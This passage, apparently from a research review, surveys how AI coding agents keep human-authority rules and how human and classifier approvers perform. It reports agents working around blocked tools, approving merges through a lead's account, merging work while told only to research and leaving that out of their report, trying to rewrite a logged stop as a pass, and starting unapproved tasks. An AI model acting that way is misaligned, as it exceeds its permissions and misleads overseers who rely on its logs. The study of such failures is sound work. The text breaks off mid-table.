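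Boundary-Bench doesn't measure conformance itself, because Davidovich and colleagues never told the agents about the restrictions. The agents saw only ordinary system errors, and it is reasonable to try to get around an unexplained error. Still, the restrictions rarely made them give up. On the 82 solvable tasks, the share of runs that failed unusually early rose only from 2.4% to 2.7%, while the share that ran out of time rose from 12.0% to 16.4% and the share with a wrong solution from 12.8% to 15.5%. The researchers also read 200 restricted runs by GPT-5.6 Luna on two tasks and found that almost all of the extra cost came from workarounds, such as building a blocked tool from its source code. If a protocol tells agents to report blocked steps, testers should look for such workarounds.

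Restrictions may hurt task performance less if the agent learns why it was blocked. *ActPlane* (2026) describes software that blocks forbidden operations in the operating system and returns an explanation to the agent. On 21 coding tasks, this improved scores overall, including on checks unrelated to the rules. The researchers had selected tasks whose rules an operating system can enforce, and another AI agent refined the rules during the test, so the result isn't directly comparable with Boundary-Bench. Still, explaining a refusal takes little effort and is probably worth trying.

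### Written procedures can also change the success rate

Rules that nobody enforces can still affect success, since the agent has to read them and may spend effort on them. Johnson and Naimi (2026) tested this in *When Agent Governance Helps*, using healthcare administrative tasks that again involved no coding. They compared results on the same tasks with and without a governance procedure of about 5,200 characters placed before each task.

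| Model and type of task | Completed without the procedure | Completed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, treatment approvals | 6 of 25 | 10 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, treatment approvals | 3 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, treatment approvals | 7 of 25 | 7 of 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, care management | 6 of 24 | 2 of 24 |

A smaller model, Qwen3.6 35B, completed 2 of 20 tasks without the procedure and 1 with it. It completed 4 when the researchers replaced the procedure with one sentence telling it to check that its changes had been saved. These samples are too small to show how large any effect is, but they make it doubtful that a governance document helps or harms every agent in the same way.

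Johnson and Naimi didn't measure whether the agents followed the procedure, and none of the tests used its approval gates. A long document can raise success by reminding the agent to check its work, or lower it by distracting the agent from the task. Neither change shows that the agent obeyed the rules about authority. A team that adds a protocol to its project files should measure conformance directly, and run its ordinary tasks with and without the file to see whether the file hurts performance.

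### Do more capable agents conform better?

There is some evidence that agents that complete more tasks also keep more rules. If this held generally, separate conformance tests would matter less, because a team could choose the agent with the highest success rate. Across the 19 combinations in ANCHOR, the rank correlation between completion and the share of checks passed was 0.91, where 1 would mean identical rankings. In ProcCtrlBench, fragile success in Claude Code fell from 15.4% with Claude Sonnet 4 to 12.1% with Sonnet 4.5 and 10.8% with Sonnet 4.6. He and colleagues also report that their process scores mostly preserve the ranking by outcome.

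But a correlation between agents doesn't carry over to individual runs. The agents that rank so consistently in ANCHOR kept every rule almost as rarely when they completed the task as when they failed it. A more capable agent can also produce more working code that breaks a rule, because it produces more working code overall. In Zhu and colleagues' results, DeepSeek-V3.2 in OpenCode completed 83 tasks and broke a rule in 79 of them, while GPT-5.4 completed 130 and broke a rule in 112. GPT-5.4 is better on both measures, but a team that merged every change that passed the tests would merge 33 more rule-breaking changes from it than from DeepSeek-V3.2.

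The correlation may also depend on the kind of rule. Rules that tell an agent to reproduce a bug, run the right tests and report the results accurately require much the same skills as fixing the bug, so a test of these rules partly measures capability. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of benchmarks for agent safety, cites earlier work showing that apparent progress in safety can be entangled with general capability. It also cites a comparison of 12 models in which four safety benchmarks agreed poorly with each other, so a good result on one may not carry over to another.

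More capable agents probably follow more of the rules that ask for careful work. There is much weaker evidence that they are better at following rules about authority, which often require the agent to leave work undone. In AuthorizationBench, completion and overstepping were uncorrelated across configurations. In RepoComplianceBench, GPT-5.5 ran the required checks in about nine out of ten runs but almost never refused banned work. It is still an open question whether more capable agents are better at respecting limits on their authority, and success rates can't settle it.

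### One combined score or several

Some benchmarks combine the two measures by counting a success only if the agent broke no rule. *AutoOntologyBench* (2026), which tests agents on organizing structured knowledge, reports this as "valid task success" next to the ordinary success rate, along with the cost of each valid success.

*sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres and colleagues, 2026) is a stricter version for coding agents. Senior engineers wrote 60 software tasks, each with a list of criteria that the agent never sees. An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion in the two most serious categories, and 54% of those criteria concern something other than working code. For example, an attempt can fail if the final report mentions a check the agent never ran. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest pass rate at 52.2%, followed by Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 50.6%. GPT-6.1 Sol's pass rate was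 33.9%.

A combined score is hard to inflate because an agent gets no credit for doing nothing or for finishing the task by breaking the rules. It also roughly measures how much of the agent's work a team can use, which is what the team wants to know. But two very different agents can have the same score.

| Out of 100 runs | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded and kept every rule | 40 | 40 |
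| Succeeded but broke a rule | 40 | 5 |
| Failed but kept every rule | 5 | 50 |
| Failed and broke a rule | 15 | 5 |
| Success rate (S) | 80% | 45% |
| Share that kept every rule (K) | 45% | 90% |

Both agents have a combined score of 40%. Agent D often fails to finish, which wastes the team's time. Agent C breaks a rule in more than half of its runs, and many of those runs look like successes. For work on a production database, most teams should prefer Agent D.

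Reporting S and K separately reveals this difference but leaves x uncertain. From S and K alone, a reader would know only that Agent C succeeded while breaking a rule in between 35% and 55% of its runs. If the report also gives the combined score J, the reader can calculate x as S − J and then fill in the rest of the two-by-two table.

Even with a combined score, a run that stops correctly still fails the task. Defining success for each task according to the protocol solves this problem. If the protocol requires the agent to stop and report, doing so should count as success. Heiner and colleagues do something like this in tasks where the right output is an explanation of why the obvious change would cause a larger problem. However, nobody answers questions during their runs, so an agent that ends by asking one can't continue with an answer.

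Combined scores are also sensitive to judging errors. Each sudo L7 task has about six criteria that can fail an attempt. If a judge wrongly rejected 5% of the criteria that an agent had met, and these errors were independent, more than a quarter of flawless attempts would fail. Heiner and colleagues compared three candidate LLM judges with engineers, and each agreed with an engineer on 85% to 86% of verdicts, about as often as two engineers agreed with each other. The score is more reliable when fewer rules can fail a run, so a team could fail the whole run when an agent bypasses an approval gate and report compliance with formatting rules separately.

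Finally, the benchmarks differ on whether a blocked attempt counts as a violation. *AutoOntologyBench* counts only forbidden actions that took effect, while Banerjee and colleagues also count forbidden calls that the tool rejected. The difference matters most when the harness enforces the rules. If the harness blocks all forbidden actions, there are no violations under *AutoOntologyBench*'s definition, and valid success equals ordinary success however often the agent attempts a forbidden action.

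## Experiments on the people and classifiers that approve actions

An agent can wait for approval every time it is required and still get it from someone who hasn't really considered the request. To measure how often this happens, researchers need requests for which they already know the right answer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a large experiment of this kind. In auto mode, a classifier handles most approvals instead of the user. The classifier is a language model used only to allow or block the agent's next action.

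### One dangerous command for each tester

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a prepared test environment and answered the agent's permission prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only the text of the prompt had changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals. The auto mode classifier judged the same commands.

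The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89.0%). Both blocked 137 commands, only the classifier blocked 800, only the testers blocked 6, and neither blocked the remaining 110.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers and the classifier judged the same commands, so the classifier can't have done better by getting easier ones. The testers would have added little as a second check, since requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier stopped alone. However, a person who saw only the requests the classifier had let through might read them more carefully, which the experiment didn't test.

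Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request as requests pile up. But Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized the position of the dangerous prompt. If testers who click through quickly also get through more prompts, some of the decline would reflect differences between testers rather than fatigue. Fatigue is also the smaller part of the problem, since testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session.

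The company sells the product and published the experiment in an announcement promoting it, so an independent replication would be valuable. The testers also had nothing to lose if a destructive command ran, because they were working in someone else's test environment, and some may have assumed it was disposable. An engineer with customer data at stake would probably block more. But even blocking four times as many commands as these testers did would have stopped only 54%, well short of the classifier.

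The published results also cover only dangerous commands, so an approver that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Evidence about harmless actions comes from a separate test in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, where the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls from employees' sessions. After a block, Claude usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user, who may then approve the action.

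### What approval rates can show

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click through by reflex. However, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents to them.

Neither figure is strong evidence of how carefully people read. A user may reject a plan because another approach seems better, whereas most permission prompts are for routine commands that should be approved. If 98% of requests were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 98%. OpenAI's automated reviewer for Codex approves about 99% of the requests it receives, which OpenAI presents as a good result. A tester can't distinguish a careful reviewer from a careless one without knowing how many of the requests should have been rejected.

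Users' settings are better evidence that people often don't decide whether to approve each action. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approve by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. Most (76.6%) said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Anthropic's testers were different people in a different setting, but they approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands, so a team shouldn't rely on what its engineers say about how careful they are.

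Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't always review its actions carefully before approving them, according to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026). The survey asked 203 developers how often they approve seven types of agent action without close review, such as running destructive commands or reading files with secrets. Among developers who carefully review most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approve at least one type without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code, so reviewing the code afterwards doesn't make up for a careless approval.

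Developers who knew of the risks were not more cautious. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more requests. Wu and colleagues treat the result as exploratory, and all the data are self-reported. Still, it suggests that a training session about past incidents may not fix careless approval.

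If attention runs out, asking about more actions could make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explored this with a simulation based on 125 labeled agent actions. The simulated reviewer is perfectly reliable up to a capacity of C requests and then gets worse. At request number n, the probability of catching a dangerous action is:

```
reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))
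```

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches half of the dangerous actions at the 50th request and a fifth from the 65th onward. When the system sent every action to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent only the 64% of actions with the highest risk scores.

Turan's simulation involved no people, and Turan acknowledges that the benefit of asking less follows from the assumed curve. Anthropic's experiment supports the curve's downward slope but not its starting point. The simulated reviewer misses nothing when fresh, whereas Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands from the beginning. Cutting the number of prompts would therefore probably help less than the simulation suggests, unless people also read the remaining ones better.

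### Flagged sessions from real use

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real work. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Deleting rows from a production database, for example, counted as serious harm. The model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

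These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they depend on what the monitoring flags. Suppose both modes had the same total number of sessions, and 63 in each involved serious harm. If the monitoring flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including those 63 in each mode, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though auto mode had prevented no serious harm. The monitoring might flag more harmless sessions in auto mode if, say, it also flags blocked attempts. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in either mode.

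Users also choose which mode to use. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, so users who follow this advice do their riskiest work with manual approval. That alone could make the rate of serious harm higher under manual approval. The comparison is consistent with auto mode being safer, but it is much weaker evidence than the tester experiment, where both approvers judged the same commands.

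### Three error rates for one kind of classifier

The auto mode classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester experiment. Two other tests of the same kind of classifier produced quite different figures.

| Test | What the test sampled | Unsafe actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester experiment | Clearly dangerous commands, one per tester | 11% |
| Employees' sessions | 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 17% |
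| AmPermBench | 142 unsafe actions in deliberately ambiguous tasks | 81% |

The first two figures are compatible. The classifier missed nine of 52 actions (17%), and with so few actions the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes overstepping that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to detect.

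*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) introduces AmPermBench, a set of 128 prompts for four kinds of operations work: deleting old branches, canceling jobs, restarting services and removing stored files. The prompts vary in how directly they state the request, how many objects it seems to cover and how much is at stake. In one, the user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812", and the system also contains a job with almost the same name that the agent must leave alone. Each prompt has a fixed list of the objects the agent may change.

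Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked on each task in auto mode and tried to change something 253 times. An LLM judge compared each attempt with the list, and a human annotator who rechecked 50 of them agreed with the judge on 44. Of the 142 unsafe actions, 115 went through.

Some of these actions never reached the classifier, because auto mode exempts certain kinds of routine action from review. The classifier missed 64 of the 91 unsafe actions it did review (70.3%), so gaps in coverage explain only a small part of the difference from Anthropic's figures. Tasks that involve removing stored files account for 78 of the 115 misses. Without them, the miss rate would be 37 of 58 (64%), still several times Anthropic's figures.

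Most of the gap probably comes from differences in what the tests require the classifier to detect. A clearly dangerous command is recognizable from its text, but a command in AmPermBench to cancel one job looks routine and is unsafe only because the job belongs to someone else. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the results of those commands, so it may not have the information needed to tell who owns the job. Anthropic withholds the results because hostile text in them could influence the decision, and withholds the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't argue for its action.

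Anthropic's 52 cases show the same weakness in a milder form. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" as consent to overwrite the branch's history, which the request didn't mention. So the classifier seems better at recognizing damage than at judging what someone has authorized, and a human-authority protocol depends on the second skill.

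The miss rate a team should expect depends on its mix of unsafe actions, so none of the three figures is a reliable estimate of it. If half of a team's unsafe actions resembled the tester commands and half resembled AmPermBench's, the classifier would miss about 46% of them. Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their rate directly with Anthropic's 17%. They tested the version in use in April 2026, and Anthropic has since given the classifier more information about the user's project, which may have improved it.

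The miss rate also reflects a choice about how often to interrupt. The classifier has a fast first stage that flags anything suspicious and a second that reasons about the flagged actions. The first stage alone would miss 6.6% of the real overeager actions but block 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding the second stage lowers the share of ordinary actions blocked to 0.4% but raises the miss rate to 17%. The classifier often makes both kinds of error on ambiguous requests. In AmPermBench, it blocked 22 of the 69 safe actions it reviewed.

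OpenAI's equivalent for Codex is called Auto-review. Codex normally works in a sandbox and has to ask before acting outside it. With Auto-review, a second agent answers these requests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustration from OpenAI's own use. Out of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and 720 go to the reviewer, which approves 713 and denies 7. After four of the denials Codex finds a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stops and asks the user, who would have been interrupted 720 times under manual approval.

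In tests on invented cases of overstepping, Auto-review failed to deny 9.7%. This is close to the 11% that the classifier missed in the tester experiment, and the developer chose the cases in both. Trębacz and colleagues judged how unobtrusive the reviewer is partly by whether it approved requests that users had approved. This is a fair measure of convenience, but a poor measure of the reviewer's judgment if users were approving requests without considering them.

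### Giving the approver better information

People may approve bad requests because the approval prompt doesn't give them enough information to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that uninformative prompts, such as one showing only the command "python3 setup.py", contributed to 31 of them.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2026 experiment on whether more information helps people decide which agent requests to approve. Eighty volunteers approved or denied requests from an agent that handled email, documents and purchasing. In one case, the user has told the agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor report.csv. The recipient and file name look fine, but the agent built the file from the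 raw invoices.

Each volunteer used one of four interfaces and made 12 decisions, half of them on requests that broke the user's instructions.

| What the interface showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 66 of 120 | 110 of 120 | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 52 of 120 | 108 of 120 | 23.4 s |
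| The user's instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 39 of 120 | 105 of 120 | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organized around the action's consequence | 29 of 120 | 103 of 120 | 33.2 s |

Unsafe approvals fell by more than half from the first interface to the last, while approvals of legitimate requests fell only slightly, so the volunteers hadn't simply become more reluctant to approve anything. Most of the improvement came from adding information. The last step only reorganized that information and may have had no effect. The adjusted estimate for that step was a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8.

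Better decisions took about twice as long. At median speeds, a hundred requests would take about 27 minutes with the first interface and 55 minutes with the last. A developer who gets dozens of prompts a day may not accept the extra time, so detailed prompts are most practical for the few decisions that a protocol reserves for people.

The experiment can't show whether the benefit would last. Half of the requests were unsafe, which gave the volunteers reason to stay alert, and each volunteer made only 12 decisions. Even with the plainest interface, they denied 45% of the unsafe requests, while Anthropic's testers blocked only 13.6% of dangerous commands. The frequency of unsafe requests is a likely reason for the difference, though the tasks and people differed too. A useful follow-up would give developers hundreds of coding requests, only a few of them unsafe, and compare the same interfaces.

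### Permission rules that users write in advance

A person could also make the decision before the work starts, when there is time to think. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who don't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond the assigned tasks.

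One group approved or denied every action. In a second group, a model let some actions through and sent the rest, including all seven that went too far, to the participant. Each person in the third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

The group with its own rules blocked the smallest share of excessive actions, 39.6%, compared with 59.6% in the group that decided on every action and 53.9% in the group with the model. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference from the group that decided on every action was statistically reliable.

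Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the action came up. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when the assistant asked, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Every private-data action in the simulated day was excessive, so participants would have lost nothing by choosing "never" for private data, but only 10 of 35 did.

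Fatigue doesn't explain this well, because people with rules saw fewer prompts (an average of 10.9, compared with 18) and approved a larger share of the excessive actions they were asked about. Selection may explain part of the difference, since anyone who chose "never" for a category got no prompts about it. Yan's design can't isolate the cause. Yan also added participants to the rules group after the initial random assignment, although the main analysis followed a plan published beforehand.

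These approvals may not have been failures. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, and 30 of the 34 people in the first group approved it. Nobody had asked for the call, but many who approved it probably wanted it once the assistant suggested it. A person in charge who knowingly approves an action has authorized it, even if it wasn't part of the original request. The study therefore measures how often people kept to the assigned task, which isn't quite the same as how often they lost control of the agent.

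Participants in all three groups felt they had a lot of control, so asking people whether they feel in control won't show which design stops more actions.

The most useful lesson for a coding team is that an "ask" rule only postpones a decision. If nobody should ever let an agent delete a production backup, a "never" rule makes that decision in advance, while an approval gate leaves it to whoever is on call.

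### Does a classifier's approval count as human authority?

A classifier that blocks a dangerous database change protects the company better than an on-call engineer who approves it without reading it. If an approval gate is only meant to prevent damage, the tester experiment is a fairly strong argument for using classifiers, at least for dangers that are obvious from the command.

A classifier can block harmful changes, but a protocol may reserve a decision for Priya for other reasons. She may know that a sale starts at noon and that a slow database would do more harm than usual today, information that isn't in the agent's session. She can also be asked afterwards why she agreed, and unlike a classifier, she can take responsibility for a change she permitted.

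A classifier also makes a narrower decision than an approver does. Anthropic instructs its classifier to treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. When the classifier allows an action, it has either found no rule against it or concluded that the user's earlier statements cover it. Those earlier statements aren't enough under a rule that requires fresh approval for each production change.

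Delegation can still be legitimate, but the decision to delegate has to come from someone with the authority to make it. A manager can let a deputy sign for purchases below some limit, and a team can let a classifier approve package installations. A developer who turns on auto mode can delegate approvals that were theirs to give, but can't delegate approvals that were Priya's to give.

Default settings make it harder to establish whether a person chose to delegate approvals. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode is the default on every plan from version 2.1.283. A classifier therefore handles approvals for anyone who never changes the settings, though they may not have chosen this. Under an explicit protocol, a default setting shouldn't count as delegation by the person whose approval the protocol requires.

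Anthropic calls auto mode, in which the classifier approves actions, "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure", and its August announcement still recommends personal review of such changes. In practice, though, human review is often careless. A reasonable arrangement is to let a classifier handle routine actions and send a short list of reserved decisions to a named person, with enough information to judge each one. Anthropic states that a user's permission rules still apply before the classifier does, except for very broad rules that allow commands, so a team can keep a rule requiring a person's approval before any production change.

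The team should then test the approvers as well as the agent. It could occasionally plant a request that they should refuse but that can't do any damage if approved, mix in harmless requests, and record both wrong approvals and wrong refusals. The team also has to mark in the run record which approvals came from the classifier. In the slow-query example, if only the classifier approved the index, adding it counts as a violation even if the change was safe, unless the protocol lets a classifier act for the on-call engineer.

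## Logs and user reports from working teams

Records from working teams show agents doing real work under rules that people wrote for their own purposes. But the teams didn't keep these records for testing, so the records often omit facts a tester needs, such as who or what gave an approval.

### Approvals through the tech lead's account

*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) analyzes all 786 pull requests that Bashi AI, a London startup with a three-person engineering team, merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026. Manji, the team's technical lead, ran many Claude Code sessions at once, and these sessions opened, approved and merged pull requests through Manji's GitHub account. The startup was preparing for a security audit and required every change to the main branch to pass a test and be approved by an account other than the author's before it was merged.

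GitHub enforced this rule without interruption from 3 October. Over the next two weeks, the team merged 263 pull requests into the main branch, not counting a bot's routine updates. For 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval was one that an agent had submitted from the lead's account.

Manji wrote a simple log check to confirm that a different account had approved the exact version the team merged, and that the test had passed on that version before the merge. All 263 merges passed the check, including the 71. In those 71, an engineer's account had opened the pull request and the lead's account had approved it, so the accounts differed as the rule required. Comparing fingerprints wouldn't help, because the approved content was correct. Detecting these cases requires knowing who was using the account, which GitHub doesn't record.

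Manji searched saved session transcripts for the commands that submit approvals and found that agents had submitted all 88 of the approvals the lead's account had given on colleagues' pull requests since 28 September. Claude Code deletes transcripts after about 30 days, so a later search would not have found this evidence.

Manji had made the decision for some of the 71 merges, which an agent then passed on, and left the decision to an agent for others. Manji kept no record of which merges were which, so the right verdict for all 71 is "unknown". If people decided the other 192, then people approved between 73% and 100% of all the merges. That assumption is uncertain, because the engineers' transcripts weren't available and one engineer said that agents draft the reviews, which the engineer checks before posting.

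GitHub's record can also omit part of a human decision. Just after the study period, the same engineer approved two pull requests on the condition that someone first fix a misleading figure. GitHub recorded both as ordinary approvals, and the lead's account merged the pull requests without the fix.

The lead's account could also turn the rule off. On 29 September, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the setting ten seconds later. Most of the later exceptions fell under an emergency procedure that the team had recorded, so they weren't necessarily disobedience. GitHub shows only the current setting, but Manji's check found the gaps because it examined each merge separately. In the five days before 3 October, 18 of 59 merges lacked a valid prior approval, a passing test or both.

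The clearest violation in the study does not appear in an approval log. In August, an agent told to do research and take no action merged two pull requests. The agent's report didn't mention the merges, so the team discovered them through a routine query. A program that checked only GitHub's data couldn't detect the violation, because that data doesn't include the agent's instructions.

Manji proposes giving agents their own accounts and counting only approvals from listed people, but the startup hadn't yet tried this.

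### When the agent keeps the log

GitHub recorded the approvals at Bashi AI, whereas the agent wrote most of the log in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*. That paper examines nine pieces of work from September and October 2026, in seven of Abdo and Brom's own projects. Four were software, and the rest were books, research material and the paper itself.

In their workflow, Claude Code writes a decision record, a specification, a plan and a task list, and the user must approve each one before the next stage begins. A main agent then hands each task to a second agent, along with a list of the files it may change. After each block of tasks, the main agent compares the sizes and modification times of the project's files with an inventory taken at the start of the round. If it finds a change that no task declared, it must stop. Almost all of these controls are instructions, so the model could ignore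 them.

The main agent flagged undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks.

| Source of the undeclared change | Checks flagged | Work stopped by the check |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud-sync program | 6 | 3 |
| Main agent, mostly at the researchers' request | 3 | 0 |
| Command that verified a task | 1 | 0 |
| Second agent | 1 | 1 |

The share of flagged checks (4.5%) is a poor measure of how often agents overstepped, because a sync program caused more than half of the flags. The stop rule is more informative. It came up at least 11 times, and the check stopped the work in four of those cases. In two others, work stopped anyway because a task had failed its own test.

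The rule probably came up more often than that. When Abdo and Brom read all 247 entries, they found more undeclared changes that the main agent had recorded as clean. On at least three occasions, the agent had also taken a new inventory that included changes made outside any task. The researchers didn't count the extra cases because it was often debatable whether a change was undeclared. They also couldn't rerun the checks, since the agent had saved inventories only for whole rounds.

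In one project, the main agent logged a stop and, seconds later, ran a script to change the entry to a pass. The script edited the wrong row, so the stop stayed in the log. The agent continued anyway and checked the next block four minutes later. Abdo and Brom could reconstruct this because they had the transcript for that project. Four of the seven projects have no transcript of the main agent's sessions, so a successful rewrite there could have gone unnoticed.

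The paper doesn't report how often the approval gates failed, but it describes one clear failure. The main agent asked whether to keep a chapter's figures or replace them with openly licensed ones. The researchers gave a vague reply, which the agent took as consent to replace the figures. It then added four tasks to the list the researchers had already approved. A reviewing agent objected that nobody had approved the new tasks, but the main agent edited them and started them within two minutes, without asking the researchers.

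The researchers later ordered the agent to undo the replacement. The file check flagged the reversal but not the replacement, presumably because the unapproved tasks had listed the files to be changed. This kind of scope check can therefore pass work that skipped an approval gate.

The second agent mostly kept to its file lists and left only one undeclared change in the project folders. But it broke other rules. For example, it deleted temporary folders without the required confirmation and refactored code nobody had asked it to change.

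Abdo and Brom designed the workflow and were its only users. Claude Code both wrote the logs and analyzed them, and no second person checked its classification of the flagged changes. The individual cases are still valuable because they describe specific actions, but the counts are less reliable.

### Supervision delegated to other agents

A team may try to solve these problems by adding agents to check the first one. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a healthcare platform whose operator had no formal software training. One agent wrote the code and others reviewed it. The operator approved each proposed approach, tried the result on a private test version and decided what went live. The system's permissions denied the agents access to production data.

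The operator could see whether a scheduling page worked, but she relied on automated monitors to tell her whether a backup was usable. Several of these confirmed only that intermediate steps had happened, not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running and reported no failure. Another report calculated its pass rate only from checks that returned a result, which left out missing checks. This is the same mistake as dropping unknown verdicts from a conformance rate. In the most serious incident, a monitor misclassified legitimate long-running work as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the platform.

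In response, the operator tested the checks by recreating a failure on purpose and confirming that the right check failed. A team could test an approval gate the same way, by sending an unapproved change through a copy of the system and seeing whether the monitor reports it.

Ferris and Bonilla relied on two interviews with the operator and six months of project records. The study covers one person and one platform, and it can't show whether the reviewing agents reduced the number of defects. It does show that a reviewing agent's report needs checking too, particularly when the person in charge can't inspect the result directly.

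### How often people review merged agent code

Public GitHub projects provide far larger samples, but they mostly show whether anyone recorded a review before a change was merged. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 2.5 million pull requests from 2,860 projects. The share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026, close to the 14% for human pull requests.

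That measure counts reviews by the person who ran the agent. Checking compliance with a rule that requires a second person takes a stricter measure, and the result then looks much worse. When Agarwal and colleagues averaged each project's figures over the whole period, they found that nobody but the author took part in the review of about 75% of agent pull requests.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) has the most recent data, covering open-source AI projects up to June 2026. The study counted only formal reviews by someone other than the pull request's author. Its AI group contains pull requests with detectable AI use, including some that people mostly wrote themselves.

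| Data | What counts as unreviewed | Agent or AI-assisted | Human or no detected AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues, February 2026, all pull requests pooled | No human review | About 12% | About 14% |
| Agarwal and colleagues, whole period, average per project | No human review | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Agarwal and colleagues, whole period, average per project | No human except the author | 74.6% | 52.0% |
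| Bodkin and colleagues, October 2025 to June 2026, pooled | No formal review by another person | About 28% | About 20% |

The last two rows use similar definitions, but their figures are very different. Averaging by project gives a small hobby project as much weight as a large one, and the earlier period includes months when people merged a lot of agent work without checking it. The 28% is probably the better current estimate for large AI projects. Bodkin and colleagues separately analyzed accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter, and found that another person reviewed fewer than 30% of those pull requests.

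Soualhi and Suleiman (2026), in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, found that 79% of merged agent pull requests in one dataset and 49% in another had no comment or review from anyone else. The data are older, from June and July 2025, and one agent, Codex, produced 90% of the unreviewed pull requests in the first dataset.

It is less clear whether people review agents' work less often than each other's. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review for 61% of agent pull requests, merged or not. But in projects with both agent and human pull requests, people took part in reviewing 30% of the agent ones and 31% of the human ones. Much of the apparent gap therefore comes from comparing different projects. However, Soualhi and Suleiman found that among contributors who couldn't merge their own work,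 64% of merged agent pull requests received a review, compared with 83% of merged human ones.

Human developers also bypass review. In five projects examined in *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), 61% of human pull requests without another person's approval were merged anyway, usually by their own author, compared with 12% of agent pull requests without such approval.

Many projects don't require a review, so none of these percentages is a violation rate. A recorded review also doesn't prove that an agent followed the protocol, because the agent may have submitted the review through a person's account, as happened at Bashi AI.

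### What users complain about

Users notice some failures that logs don't record, such as an agent doing more than they intended. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts, dated January 2025 to June 2026, from eight Reddit communities about AI agents, several of them devoted to coding tools. They developed 23 categories of failure and had a language model find and label the passages that described one. It found 6,623 such passages in 4,367 posts. The categories below are the closest to human-authority rules.

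| What users said the agent did | Passages | Share of all failure passages |
|---|---|---|
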